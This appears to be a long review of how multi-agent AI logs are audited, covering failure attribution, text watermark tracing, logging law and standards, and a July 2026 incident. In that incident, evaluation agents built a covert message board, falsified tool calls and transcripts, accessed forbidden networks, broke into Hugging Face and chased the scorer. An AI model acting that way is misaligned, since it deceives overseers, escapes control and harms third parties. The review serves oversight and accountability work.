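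For now, few companies deliberately connect their agents to those of other companies, so divided custody affects a minority of systems. But a company can end up in this situation without choosing to, because Reid and colleagues report that customers have begun sending their own agents to use services built for people. Even if a company owns every agent it deployed, its log may therefore end at a customer's agent that it knows nothing about.

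### Requests missing from the log

A log usually names the agent that performed an action, which may not be the agent that requested it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, which uses another supplier's add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not A's request, or that B chose the add-on during the run. Even Aegis, the gate that signs a record of each tool call, records the calling agent and its session but not the full chain of requests behind the call.

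The chain can also hide a breach of permissions. An agent without permission to read salary records can ask one that has it. If the second agent complies, the log shows an authorised agent reading the records. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. According to Reid and colleagues, language models are especially prone to it because their developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

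*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This suggests that full traceability is rare. The review also infers that, if the survey is representative, accountability is missing from about three-quarters of deployments. That goes too far, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine environments out of ten falls outside the 28%, although most of its deployments may be traceable.

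Much of this gap comes from poor record-keeping, and organisations can close it with existing tools. They can give each running agent its own identity instead of a shared account, link that identity to a named person, and require a signature at each handoff. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which the review describes, records a person's authorisation at the start of a session and adds a signed entry each time one agent delegates to another. Anyone with the right public key and the session's identifier can check the chain later. The signatures prove which keys passed on the authority, but not that the person who approved "prepare the quarterly report" intended an agent several steps away to delete a file.

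Signed requests are less informative when agents choose their own work. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) studies groups of agents that organise themselves. Existing systems may record the agents' messages, tool calls and task dependencies, but these records do not jointly show what work remains, who is responsible for it, and what evidence justifies marking it as done. When the researchers linked all three in one record, they could reconstruct every defect in how work was assigned and justified in both test settings.

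Sometimes no single agent is responsible for a failure. Suppose ten agents share a daily allowance of calls to a paid service, and each tries to use 12% of it. The allowance runs out before the end of the day, although no agent's use is unusual. A perfect log would show this, but an investigator could attribute the failure only to the group, or to the people who set no individual limits.

### More agents as more witnesses

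There is a good case that adding agents can make auditing easier, because a lone agent's log can't be checked against another agent's. The sender and receiver of a message can each keep a copy, so someone who wants to delete the message from the trail has to alter two logs. A fact that has passed through five agents may have left traces in all five. *PeerReview* relies on the same principle to catch machines that falsify their logs.

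A central orchestrator can make data flow easier to audit. If it carries every message, it can record them all in a single ordered log that shows both where each message went and when. Splitting a job among agents can also create evidence. A single agent that plans, carries out and checks a task may leave the reasons for its choices inside the model, whereas three agents sharing the work have to put some of that information into messages, which the orchestrator can save.

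*EAIR* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems for businesses, shows that a well-organised record can help auditors. It tested an auditing model on 100 recorded runs, 44 of which contained a planted failure in how agents interacted. The model found all 44. When it had to cite evidence, 80 of its 81 findings pointed to steps that could be located in the record, compared with 42 of 87 when it wrote a simple free-text report. Such citations let a person check a finding, but don't guarantee that it is correct. A map of the connections between agents also cut the text the model had to process by 21.9% without causing it to miss any planted failures.

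A tree is the easiest structure to record, and companies have a practical reason to prefer it apart from auditing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

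Adding logs makes a missed event much less likely only if the logs fail independently. If three independent logs each miss an event 10% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If the same harness writes all three, one fault can remove the event from every log, and the chance that all three miss it stays close to 10%. For the same reason, transcripts from a thousand agents on one harness amount to a single source of evidence about what the harness did.

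Agents' judgements are not independent either. Reid and colleagues cite research on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This applies when agents review or vote on one another's work. It doesn't apply to stored copies of messages, so two copies are good evidence that one agent sent the message to another. Agreement between two agents that the message is true is much weaker evidence, particularly if both run on the same model.

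Each agent may also see too little of an operation to recognise it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and given them to separate Claude agents. Anderson uses the case to argue that a group of agents may be impossible to monitor properly even if each member can be monitored. The pattern was visible only to someone who read many separate records together. An orchestrator's log would help if the monitoring company could see it, but here the attackers ran the orchestration.

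### When the difficulty grows

The number of agents alone is a poor guide to how hard data flow is to audit. The table lists the factors that increase or limit the work each extra agent adds for an auditor.

| Part of the trail | Harder with each added agent if | Little harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Agents write to one another freely, or share a store that does not log reads | Every message passes through one recorder |
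| Order | Agents work in parallel on data that changes | The store numbers its versions, and logs name the version read |
| Source links | New agents lengthen the chain and pass on free text | New agents work side by side, and every handoff has to name its sources |
| Shared places | Agents can reach services that nobody logs | Isolation leaves only a few logged stores |
| Custody | New agents bring new owners | One organisation owns them all, or the owners share signed logs |
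| Delegation | Agents share accounts or start others without a record | Each agent has its own identity, and requests carry a signed history |

By these measures, a small group can be harder to audit than a large one. Anthropic's proof team had 1,000 agents but one owner, one gateway and a single handoff from the lead to any helper. A chain of ten agents across five companies would have nine handoffs and five sets of records, and the full trail would last only as long as the shortest retention period. Wang and colleagues found that existing systems do little to connect provenance across agents, so current tools would also help less with the ten-agent chain.

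Whether an auditor needs the trail to verify a result also depends on the kind of result. A computer can check the finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem line by line, whichever agents wrote it and wherever they got their ideas. An auditor would need the trail only to assign credit or blame, or to find out whether an agent had broken a rule. A 60% pass rate can't be checked from the number alone, so an auditor would need the trail to verify the result itself.

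## What investigators can reconstruct from multi-agent logs

When a group of agents fails at a task, an investigator has to work out which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. They test methods for it on failed runs where the responsible agent and step are already known from human review or experiments.

### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, each labeled with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The researchers tested three ways of using a language model to identify both. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Even the strongest reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not accurate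 enough for practical use.

Steps are harder to identify partly because there are more of them. *ReCast* (2026), which proposes a newer attribution method, used 175 failed runs with an average of 25.1 candidate steps and a maximum of 59. In a 25-step run with four agents, a random guess would name the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 4% of the time. If the runs in Who&When are about as long, 14.2% step accuracy is well above chance. At that accuracy, an investigator who relied on the method would examine the wrong step about six times out of seven.

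The other difficulty is that a step is "decisive" only if changing it would have changed the outcome, which a log of what happened doesn't show directly. Suppose that in the 200-task test the orchestrator sends the first agent an outdated task file at step 3. The agent notices a mismatch at step 9 but carries on. The failure becomes visible only when the scorer fails the work at step 24, but a correction at step 3 or step 9 would have prevented it. An investigator could reasonably blame step 9, though a benchmark that labels step 3 would count that answer as wrong. The agent is easier to get right than the step, because if one agent took ten of the 25 steps, naming it is correct when the error lies in any of those ten.

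Researchers can test whether a step caused a failure by changing it and continuing the run from there. *AgenTracer* (2025) used this technique, called counterfactual replay, to label failed runs automatically. It also used fault injection, which puts a known error into a run so that the step responsible is known in advance. A small model trained on the labelled runs outperformed much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. The small model's feedback also improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. General-purpose models may therefore have done poorly at attribution partly because their training included few failures with known causes.

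More complete records should also help investigators. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 380 runs (220 of them failures) from three agent systems. According to *ReCast*, each record includes everything an agent received before it acted, its output, its tool calls and the design of the whole system. Without the inputs, an investigator cannot tell whether an agent made a mistake or passed on someone else's. The benchmark also supplies the original environments, so researchers can re-run failures.

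Few real investigations start with records this good. The benchmarks also concern ordinary failures, in which no agent has tried to hide its part.

### When only the text survives

Sometimes an investigator has no logs at all. A company might receive a report that five of a supplier's agents wrote together, copied into an email without any record of who wrote what. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a method for such cases called implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signature of each agent in the text itself. It works as follows:

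1. Each agent has its own secret key. Whenever the model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word), the software makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less, in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding tokens.
2. An auditor who holds all the keys scores every token against every agent's pattern.
3. The auditor looks for points where the best-matching agent changes, divides the text there, and assigns each segment to the agent that fits it best.

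A single token reveals very little, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of w tokens. If x(j, a) measures how well token j fits agent a's pattern, the score for agent a at position t is

f(t, a) = [x(t, a) + x(t+1, a) + … + x(t+w−1, a)] / w

A longer window gives a more reliable score but makes it harder to find the exact point where one agent stops and another begins.

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, summarises results for a method that uses only the final text to identify which agent wrote each token. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages, with a similarity to the true order of 0.912 to 0.949 out of 1. That order does not show which agents exchanged messages, because two agents' passages can be adjacent even if the agents never communicated.

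The results were much weaker when the task was to find the agent at fault. After the researchers removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts, accuracy was 21.51% to 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the alternatives. These figures aren't directly comparable with the result of more than 80%, because that test used different data and measured how well the method identified who wrote a sentence, which is easier than deciding whose mistake ruined the task. Zhang and colleagues' 53.5% on the same benchmark is a closer comparison, although they used other methods.

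Implicit execution tracing works only if each agent's software adds the pattern while the model generates text. Nian, Cao and colleagues assume that the agents are honest, but a supplier that expected to be blamed could leave the pattern out.

*TRACE* (2026), which proposes marking agents' actions instead, raises a more basic objection. An agent's log mostly stores tool calls, their settings and their results, so most of the tokens that would carry a text signature never reach the log. Many steps also allow only one sensible tool, and pushing the agent towards another would spoil its work. This is a strong objection to using text signatures for action logs, but it matters less for reports and emails, which the method was designed for. Even there, Nian and colleagues warn that recovery cannot show whether an agent followed policy or repair a tampered record, and they do not consider it a substitute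 for good logging.

### Tracing messages in the July 2026 incident

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face involved more material than people could read. OpenAI's copy of the store that the agents used as their main message board contained about 20 million files and directories. The agents began their message names with "zz", which narrowed the search to 1.2 million entries. About 87% of these were fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit the board's length limit. METR and Redwood Research looked for numbered sequences, reassembled the fragments and tried to decode the results. They identified about 6,000 files, 4,489 of which decoded successfully, and about 63,000 other messages.

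Many messages included a sender's name, but the agents had chosen these names themselves, so a name alone was weak evidence of authorship. Nineteen agents published cryptographic keys on July 13 and began to sign their messages, but they signed only 429 that day. To identify authors, the investigators therefore searched the transcripts for the tool call that had written each message. When they found a match, the message on the board and the command in its author's transcript were two records of the same event.

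The investigators also estimated how much they were missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and having an AI analyst search every transcript for each message's author.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Did not find the agent | 1 |

In three of the six partial matches, the message came after the last entry in the agent's transcript. Two others fell in periods lost to container resets, and the cause of the sixth gap is unknown. METR concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and that these transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Of the 100 messages sampled, 93 matched exactly, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 86% to 97% for the exact-match rate. A separate estimate, based on the timing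 and length of the resets, put the activity lost to them at 3% to 4%, which is consistent with the sample.

The sample came from messages on the board, so it does not show agents that only read them or conversations held elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this part of the store held at least 95% of the store's unsanctioned communication, but agents also exchanged files through outside services.

On their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators worked with up to about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their authors, but succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. This led it to supply 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the board's address. Some of these were already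 in the first set.

On that third visit, METR discovered that agents had falsified tool calls. If the investigators had stopped after the second visit, they would have missed one of their most important findings. An investigator who receives selected records should therefore check the selection against another source before drawing conclusions from what is missing.

The investigators still depended on OpenAI for both sources. They could not search its systems directly or question the main model, to which OpenAI had restricted access after the incident. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator access to the machines that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way before it was copied, but could not rule it out.

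### Rebuilding the order of events

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for steps where an agent had seen the current time, such as when it ran a command that prints the date. They then estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, they would date step 110 to 14:05. This estimate would be wrong if one of those steps took most of the ten minutes.

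To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to occur in clusters, so many of the hidden times had close neighbours, which made them easier to estimate. Where known times were sparse, estimates could be off by hours, and the largest error in the test was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, half of which fell between known times. For those, the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

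A timing error of a few minutes can change which agent appears to have done something first, even if it matters little to the general history of an attack that lasted days. On the afternoon of July 9, one agent announced a working way to falsify tool output, and others quickly copied it. At least three agents seem to have falsified output somewhat earlier, but METR notes that its estimated times may be wrong. Another case appeared to predate the message board, but METR suspects that it was misdated, out of order in the transcript, or not falsification.

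### AI analysts and their mistakes

Many of the transcripts that GPT-5.6 Sol read were millions of tokens long. The investigators used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

Investigators ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. For each stretch of a transcript, an AI model listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. A separate AI analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a sample of the others, and wrote up what it found. People checked selected passages and decided what to include.

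The analysts made mistakes that people sometimes took a long time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators also merged two categories, attempts to alter transcripts and attempts to trick the scorer, because a classifier could not reliably tell them apart.

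The analysts also produced well over a thousand pages, so the investigators did not have time to read much of the material on how agents organised their teams. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that without AI, people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

Findings about falsified tool calls are more reliable than counts of agents' motives. People can check a falsified tool call in the transcript, but the motive counts depend on a model's reading of long, confusing passages that people mostly did not check.

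### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face began its investigation without the agents' transcripts and without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes how AI analysts went through more than 17,000 recorded events. They rebuilt the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the usual days.

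Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the attack data and exposed credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

On July 28, Willison (2026) linked to a more detailed account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The passage quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* describes about 17,600 recovered actions, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from July 9 to July 13, at an average of one every 22 seconds. The evidence came from logs that the agents, despite having worked hard to alter their transcripts, had left on a third party's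 machine they had used to run code.

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, pointed out that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result. An investigator can see this only if the log records each command's settings. With only the command names, these entries would have looked like attempts to destroy the company's systems.

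Even a detailed record of actions leaves some doubt about motives. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR could read the agents' reasoning and had an AI analyst classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. The analyst found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap. Still, the results suggest that Hugging Face identified a real motive but probably not the most common one. This is understandable, since the same break-in could serve both motives.

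Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the attacker by comparing their findings. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. These matches were enough to connect the two incidents, although the companies had no shared logging system.

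### Whether organised records help auditors

The July investigators had to build many of the links between messages, actions and times themselves. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors do better when a system records such links as it works. The system, a group of agents for scientific research, saves each research question, the resulting report and the version of the code in a structured tree, so an auditor can trace a claim back to the analysis behind it.

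For each of three AI research systems, the researchers took 50 claims from the final reports and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They did this with five different selections of claims. An AI auditor then checked the claims against each system's records. Its F1 score was 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records and lower on the other two systems' records, which were less organised.

The auditor's score fell to 0.268 when it had only DiscoveryAgent's altered report. Half of the claims were false, so an auditor that flagged every claim would have scored 0.667. Without the records, the auditor probably flagged very few claims.

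The audits missed errors in the other systems' records partly because of how those records were organised. In one report, a figure for data coverage had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits caught the change. The true value was in the records, but the relevant summary only pointed to another file. Another altered report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission because the evidence was spread across separate experiments.

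In a smaller test, eight human reviewers each had an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted in a paper. The four who had only the paper and the code found one inserted error in total, an average of 0.25 each. The four who also had the records and an AI auditor found an average of 3.5. Because the second group had both, it is unclear how much the records would have helped without the AI auditor. DiscoveryAgent's own developers designed both tests.

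In one project outside these tests, the AI auditor traced some stored predictions to a download of test data that the agent had been told not to use, and identified the round in which the download happened. The researchers restored a version saved before the download, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds.

In the tests, the reports were false but the underlying records were true, so comparing the two carefully could expose the errors. Sabotage of the research itself is harder to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full research logs detected it little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.59 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

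### Warnings that did not stop the evaluation

OpenAI's staff had seen important parts of the behavior involved in the July incident before it happened. Around May 26, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report. When on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert, responders had already worked out that its agents were using the package store as an improvised message board and as a route into the network.

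After another alert on July 5, responders found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that let agents run commands on the store. OpenAI told the store's developer about the weakness the agents had used. But the leaders in charge of incident detection and response still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered.

OpenAI therefore saw the first sign more than six weeks before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and had a largely correct diagnosis two weeks before. More detailed logs would not have solved this problem, because the information existed but did not reach the people who could have recognised its importance. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

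Its new procedure aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the default was to let activity continue, and the run went on because nobody thought it had to stop.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about their plans. But responders also received the alerts of June 27 and July 5, so an earlier warning would have prevented the attack only if someone had stopped the evaluation and kept it stopped.

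## What laws, standards and labs require of agent logs

To reconstruct what happened, the July investigators depended on what OpenAI had recorded and kept. Laws, standards and companies' own commitments are starting to set minimum requirements for such records. Many require a log but are vague about what it must contain and whether an outsider can check it.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues propose five conditions for auditability that are useful for assessing these requirements. Each condition corresponds to a question that an auditor has to settle before reaching a verdict.

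| Condition | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The log shows a database query but not what the agent asked for or received |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that acted but not the one that asked it to |
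| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone can edit the log unnoticed |

A log can record every action and still be nearly useless if it leaves out the details. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details recorded for each. A log that named all 1,000 of an agent's tool calls but omitted their inputs and outputs would score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

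Lifecycle coverage matters because the same action can look innocent or suspicious depending on what came before it. In one version of the email example, a policy check blocks the agent's first message. The agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way around the check.

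Companies have to protect a log's integrity from the beginning, because a signature added later can't show whether someone had already changed the log.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

For any rule that a program can check, Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log cannot settle the question. They call the last of these undecidable. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide a rule, and R the set of fields that an auditor can recover from all the relevant log entries. The rule is decidable only if

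F ⊆ R

which means that every field in F is also in R. If a single field is missing from R, the rule is undecidable, however many entries the log contains.

Suppose a hospital forbids its agent to contact an outside service after reading patient data unless the agent has first removed the patients' names. The log has a million entries, with the time of every file access, name removal and network call, but it does not record which files contain patient data. An auditor sees that the agent opened file 4471 at 14:02 and contacted an outside service at 14:05 without removing any names in between. However many entries of this kind the log has, the auditor can't tell whether the agent broke the rule without a field showing whether the file contained patient data.

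The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and Nian and colleagues do not present it as deep. It is useful because a company can apply it before a run starts, by listing its rules and checking that the log has a field for everything they mention. If 5 of a company's 20 rules depend on human approval and the log doesn't record approvals, an auditor can decide at most 15 of them from the log alone. The auditor may still find an answer elsewhere, for example by opening file 4471, if it still exists and nobody has changed it.

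The yardstick covers only rules that a program can check. Checking a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer, for example, usually requires judgement. Nian and colleagues also don't say how high a log should score on each measure.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets logging duties for high-risk systems. These include systems used in hiring or credit decisions and systems that serve as safety components in certain products. The law distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

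According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring of it after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

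For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. An agent's log could arguably meet Article 12 without recording who approved an action, and an auditor could not then tell from the log whether a rule about approvals had been followed.

The Act's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (European Union, 2024) also requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them with the documents that financial law already requires. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. Article 21 lets a public authority demand access to a provider's logs if it gives reasons.

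Providers only have to keep the logs they control. If a bank runs a hiring agent on its own servers, the bank may hold the whole transcript and the provider none of it. The company that supplies the language model may hold a copy of every call. That copy would be the best independent record, but the company could delete it after 30 days. The Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to require the model company to keep its copies for six months as well.

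None of these articles requires tamper evidence. A provider could keep its log in an ordinary text file that its own staff can edit and still meet the retention rule. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by unauthorised outsiders, so it offers little protection against an owner who rewrites the log. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 12, and these could recommend tamper evidence.

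### Later dates and exemptions

The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 without changing them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The lawmakers' reasons included delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

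Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a company that sells its first unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones without meeting the logging rules. Frequent updates to agents should end many of these exemptions, but regulators will have to decide whether a new language model in an otherwise unchanged product counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

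The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for products already covered by laws that protect people equally well, and it has until August 2, 2027 to specify these cases. Machinery now falls under its own law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.

The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a system goes on the market. The 200-task test would therefore fall outside Article 12, even if the lab later used the 60% pass rate to decide whether to sell the model. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but it sets no format for agents' logs.

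### Incident reports in California and New York

Two US state laws depend on logs without regulating them directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours.

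One kind of incident under the California law is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that falsified its transcript to escape monitoring might meet this definition, but the main evidence would be in that transcript.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives a developer little reason to look for incidents. OpenAI connected the July intrusion to its own agents a week after Hugging Face cut off their access, and that week would probably not have counted towards a deadline. A developer with worse logs might never make the connection and so never have to report.

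### Published standards and community guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage AI. One of its controls has the organisation decide at which stages of an AI system's life to keep event logs, which must at least cover the period when the system is in use. A certificate means that an auditor approved the organisation's management process, which does not show that any particular log is complete or unaltered.

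ISO/IEC 24970 specifically covers AI system logging and could give providers a common way to meet Article 12. It was still a draft in 2025.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, in 2025. The standard calls for companies to log their systems' actions and outputs so that investigators can use the records after an incident. Companies adopt it voluntarily, often to reassure customers and insurers.

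*Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025), from the web-security group OWASP, lists "repudiation and untraceability" as a threat, meaning that nobody can trace an agent's action or prove who was responsible. OWASP recommends detailed logs with cryptographic verification, which comes closer to the integrity condition than the AI Act does, but this is voluntary community guidance.

### An individual draft for agent audit trails

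*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the most detailed format for agent logs. It is an individual draft, submitted in March 2026 to the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit such a draft, and a submission carries no endorsement. No IETF group had adopted this one, and its first version was due to expire on September 29, 2026.

Every entry in Sharif's format has 11 required fields, including the agent, the session, the type of action, its outcome and a hash of the previous entry. The seven types of action include tool calls, delegation to another agent and referral to a human. If a crash interrupts the log, the agent has to add an entry documenting the gap when it resumes. If an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path gets its own session, and the original session has to refer to each new one.

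Integrity protection is also reasonably strong because the hash chain is compulsory, although signatures are optional. Sharif recommends storing a final hash of each session in a separate append-only system, which would expose a rebuilt chain if the log's owner could not also change that system.

The format is weaker for checking whether an agent followed policy because it has no required field for human approval, only an optional one for recording that a person intervened or overrode the agent. The format also replaces tool inputs and outputs with their hashes. If a rule forbids emails to addresses outside the company, the log will show that the agent called the email tool but not whom it wrote to. The auditor would need the original text, which Sharif allows companies to store in a separate system but does not require them to keep.

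Sharif also maps the format to several laws and standards, but companies should not treat that mapping as proof of compliance. He says Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs to follow recognised standards, but the adopted text contains no such requirement. He also places the six-month retention rule in Article 12, when it is in Article 19. The mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 is also his own, and ISO has not approved it.

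### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research. In a companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles and divide the work among the companies involved:

- Developers of agents build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
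- Deployers adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident and set up alerts.
- Whoever operates the orchestration layer keeps the trail coherent across agents and organisations.

Making the orchestrator responsible for the multi-agent trail is sensible when one exists. But an orchestrator's log would have left out much of what mattered in July, when agents communicated through a package store. The rule also leaves nobody responsible when a customer's own agent contacts a company's agent without a shared orchestrator. And if the orchestrator belongs to one party in a dispute, its log is not independent evidence, so the other companies still need their own records.

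Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. They cite the OECD's call for traceability, a Chinese framework that requires operational logs, advice from China's computer emergency centre on auditing the logs of open-source agents, and Article 12. These examples support only part of the conclusion, because none of them, as the paper describes them, mentions tamper evidence.

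The table compares the three most specific texts with the five conditions.

| Condition | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Sharif's draft | Singapore principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Events relevant to three purposes | Every action, with tool inputs and outputs as hashes | Tool calls with inputs, outputs and outcomes |
| Whole run | Capability required over the system's lifetime | Start, errors and gaps required; closing entry recommended | Includes reasoning and rejected plans |
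| Checkable rules | No general list of fields | Approval not a required field | No list of fields |
| Attribution | Named people for biometric checks only | Acting agent and delegations, but not the user behind them | Trail across agents left to the orchestrator |
| Integrity | Not required | Hash chain required, signatures optional | Tamper evidence left to deployers |

The AI Act is the only one of the three that is legally binding, and it is the least demanding on integrity.

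### What companies have committed to

Companies have published several designs for better logs. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's approach to agent security calls for logging inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and, where feasible, reasoning steps. Google also warns that attackers may target these logs for their sensitive data, so companies have to secure them separately. OpenAI has proposed giving users a ledger of an agent's actions so they can check its work without approving every step. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework would tie every action to a cryptographically anchored chain of evidence. Alibaba Cloud keeps tamper-evident records of changes to the credentials that agents use.

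These are proposals, frameworks and product features, so they don't show what each company records about its own internal agents. Google's design is strongest on recoverable actions, and IBM's is strongest on integrity. OpenAI's ledger would give some evidence to people outside the company running the agent, although that company would still write the ledger.

OpenAI's plan after the July incident sets time limits for notifying staff and pausing a suspicious run. Faster responses do not make a log more complete or harder to falsify, and they depend on monitors that read the same records the agents had begun to falsify. Anthropic has agreed with METR on an independent investigation of its four incidents, but METR will still depend on the records that exist.

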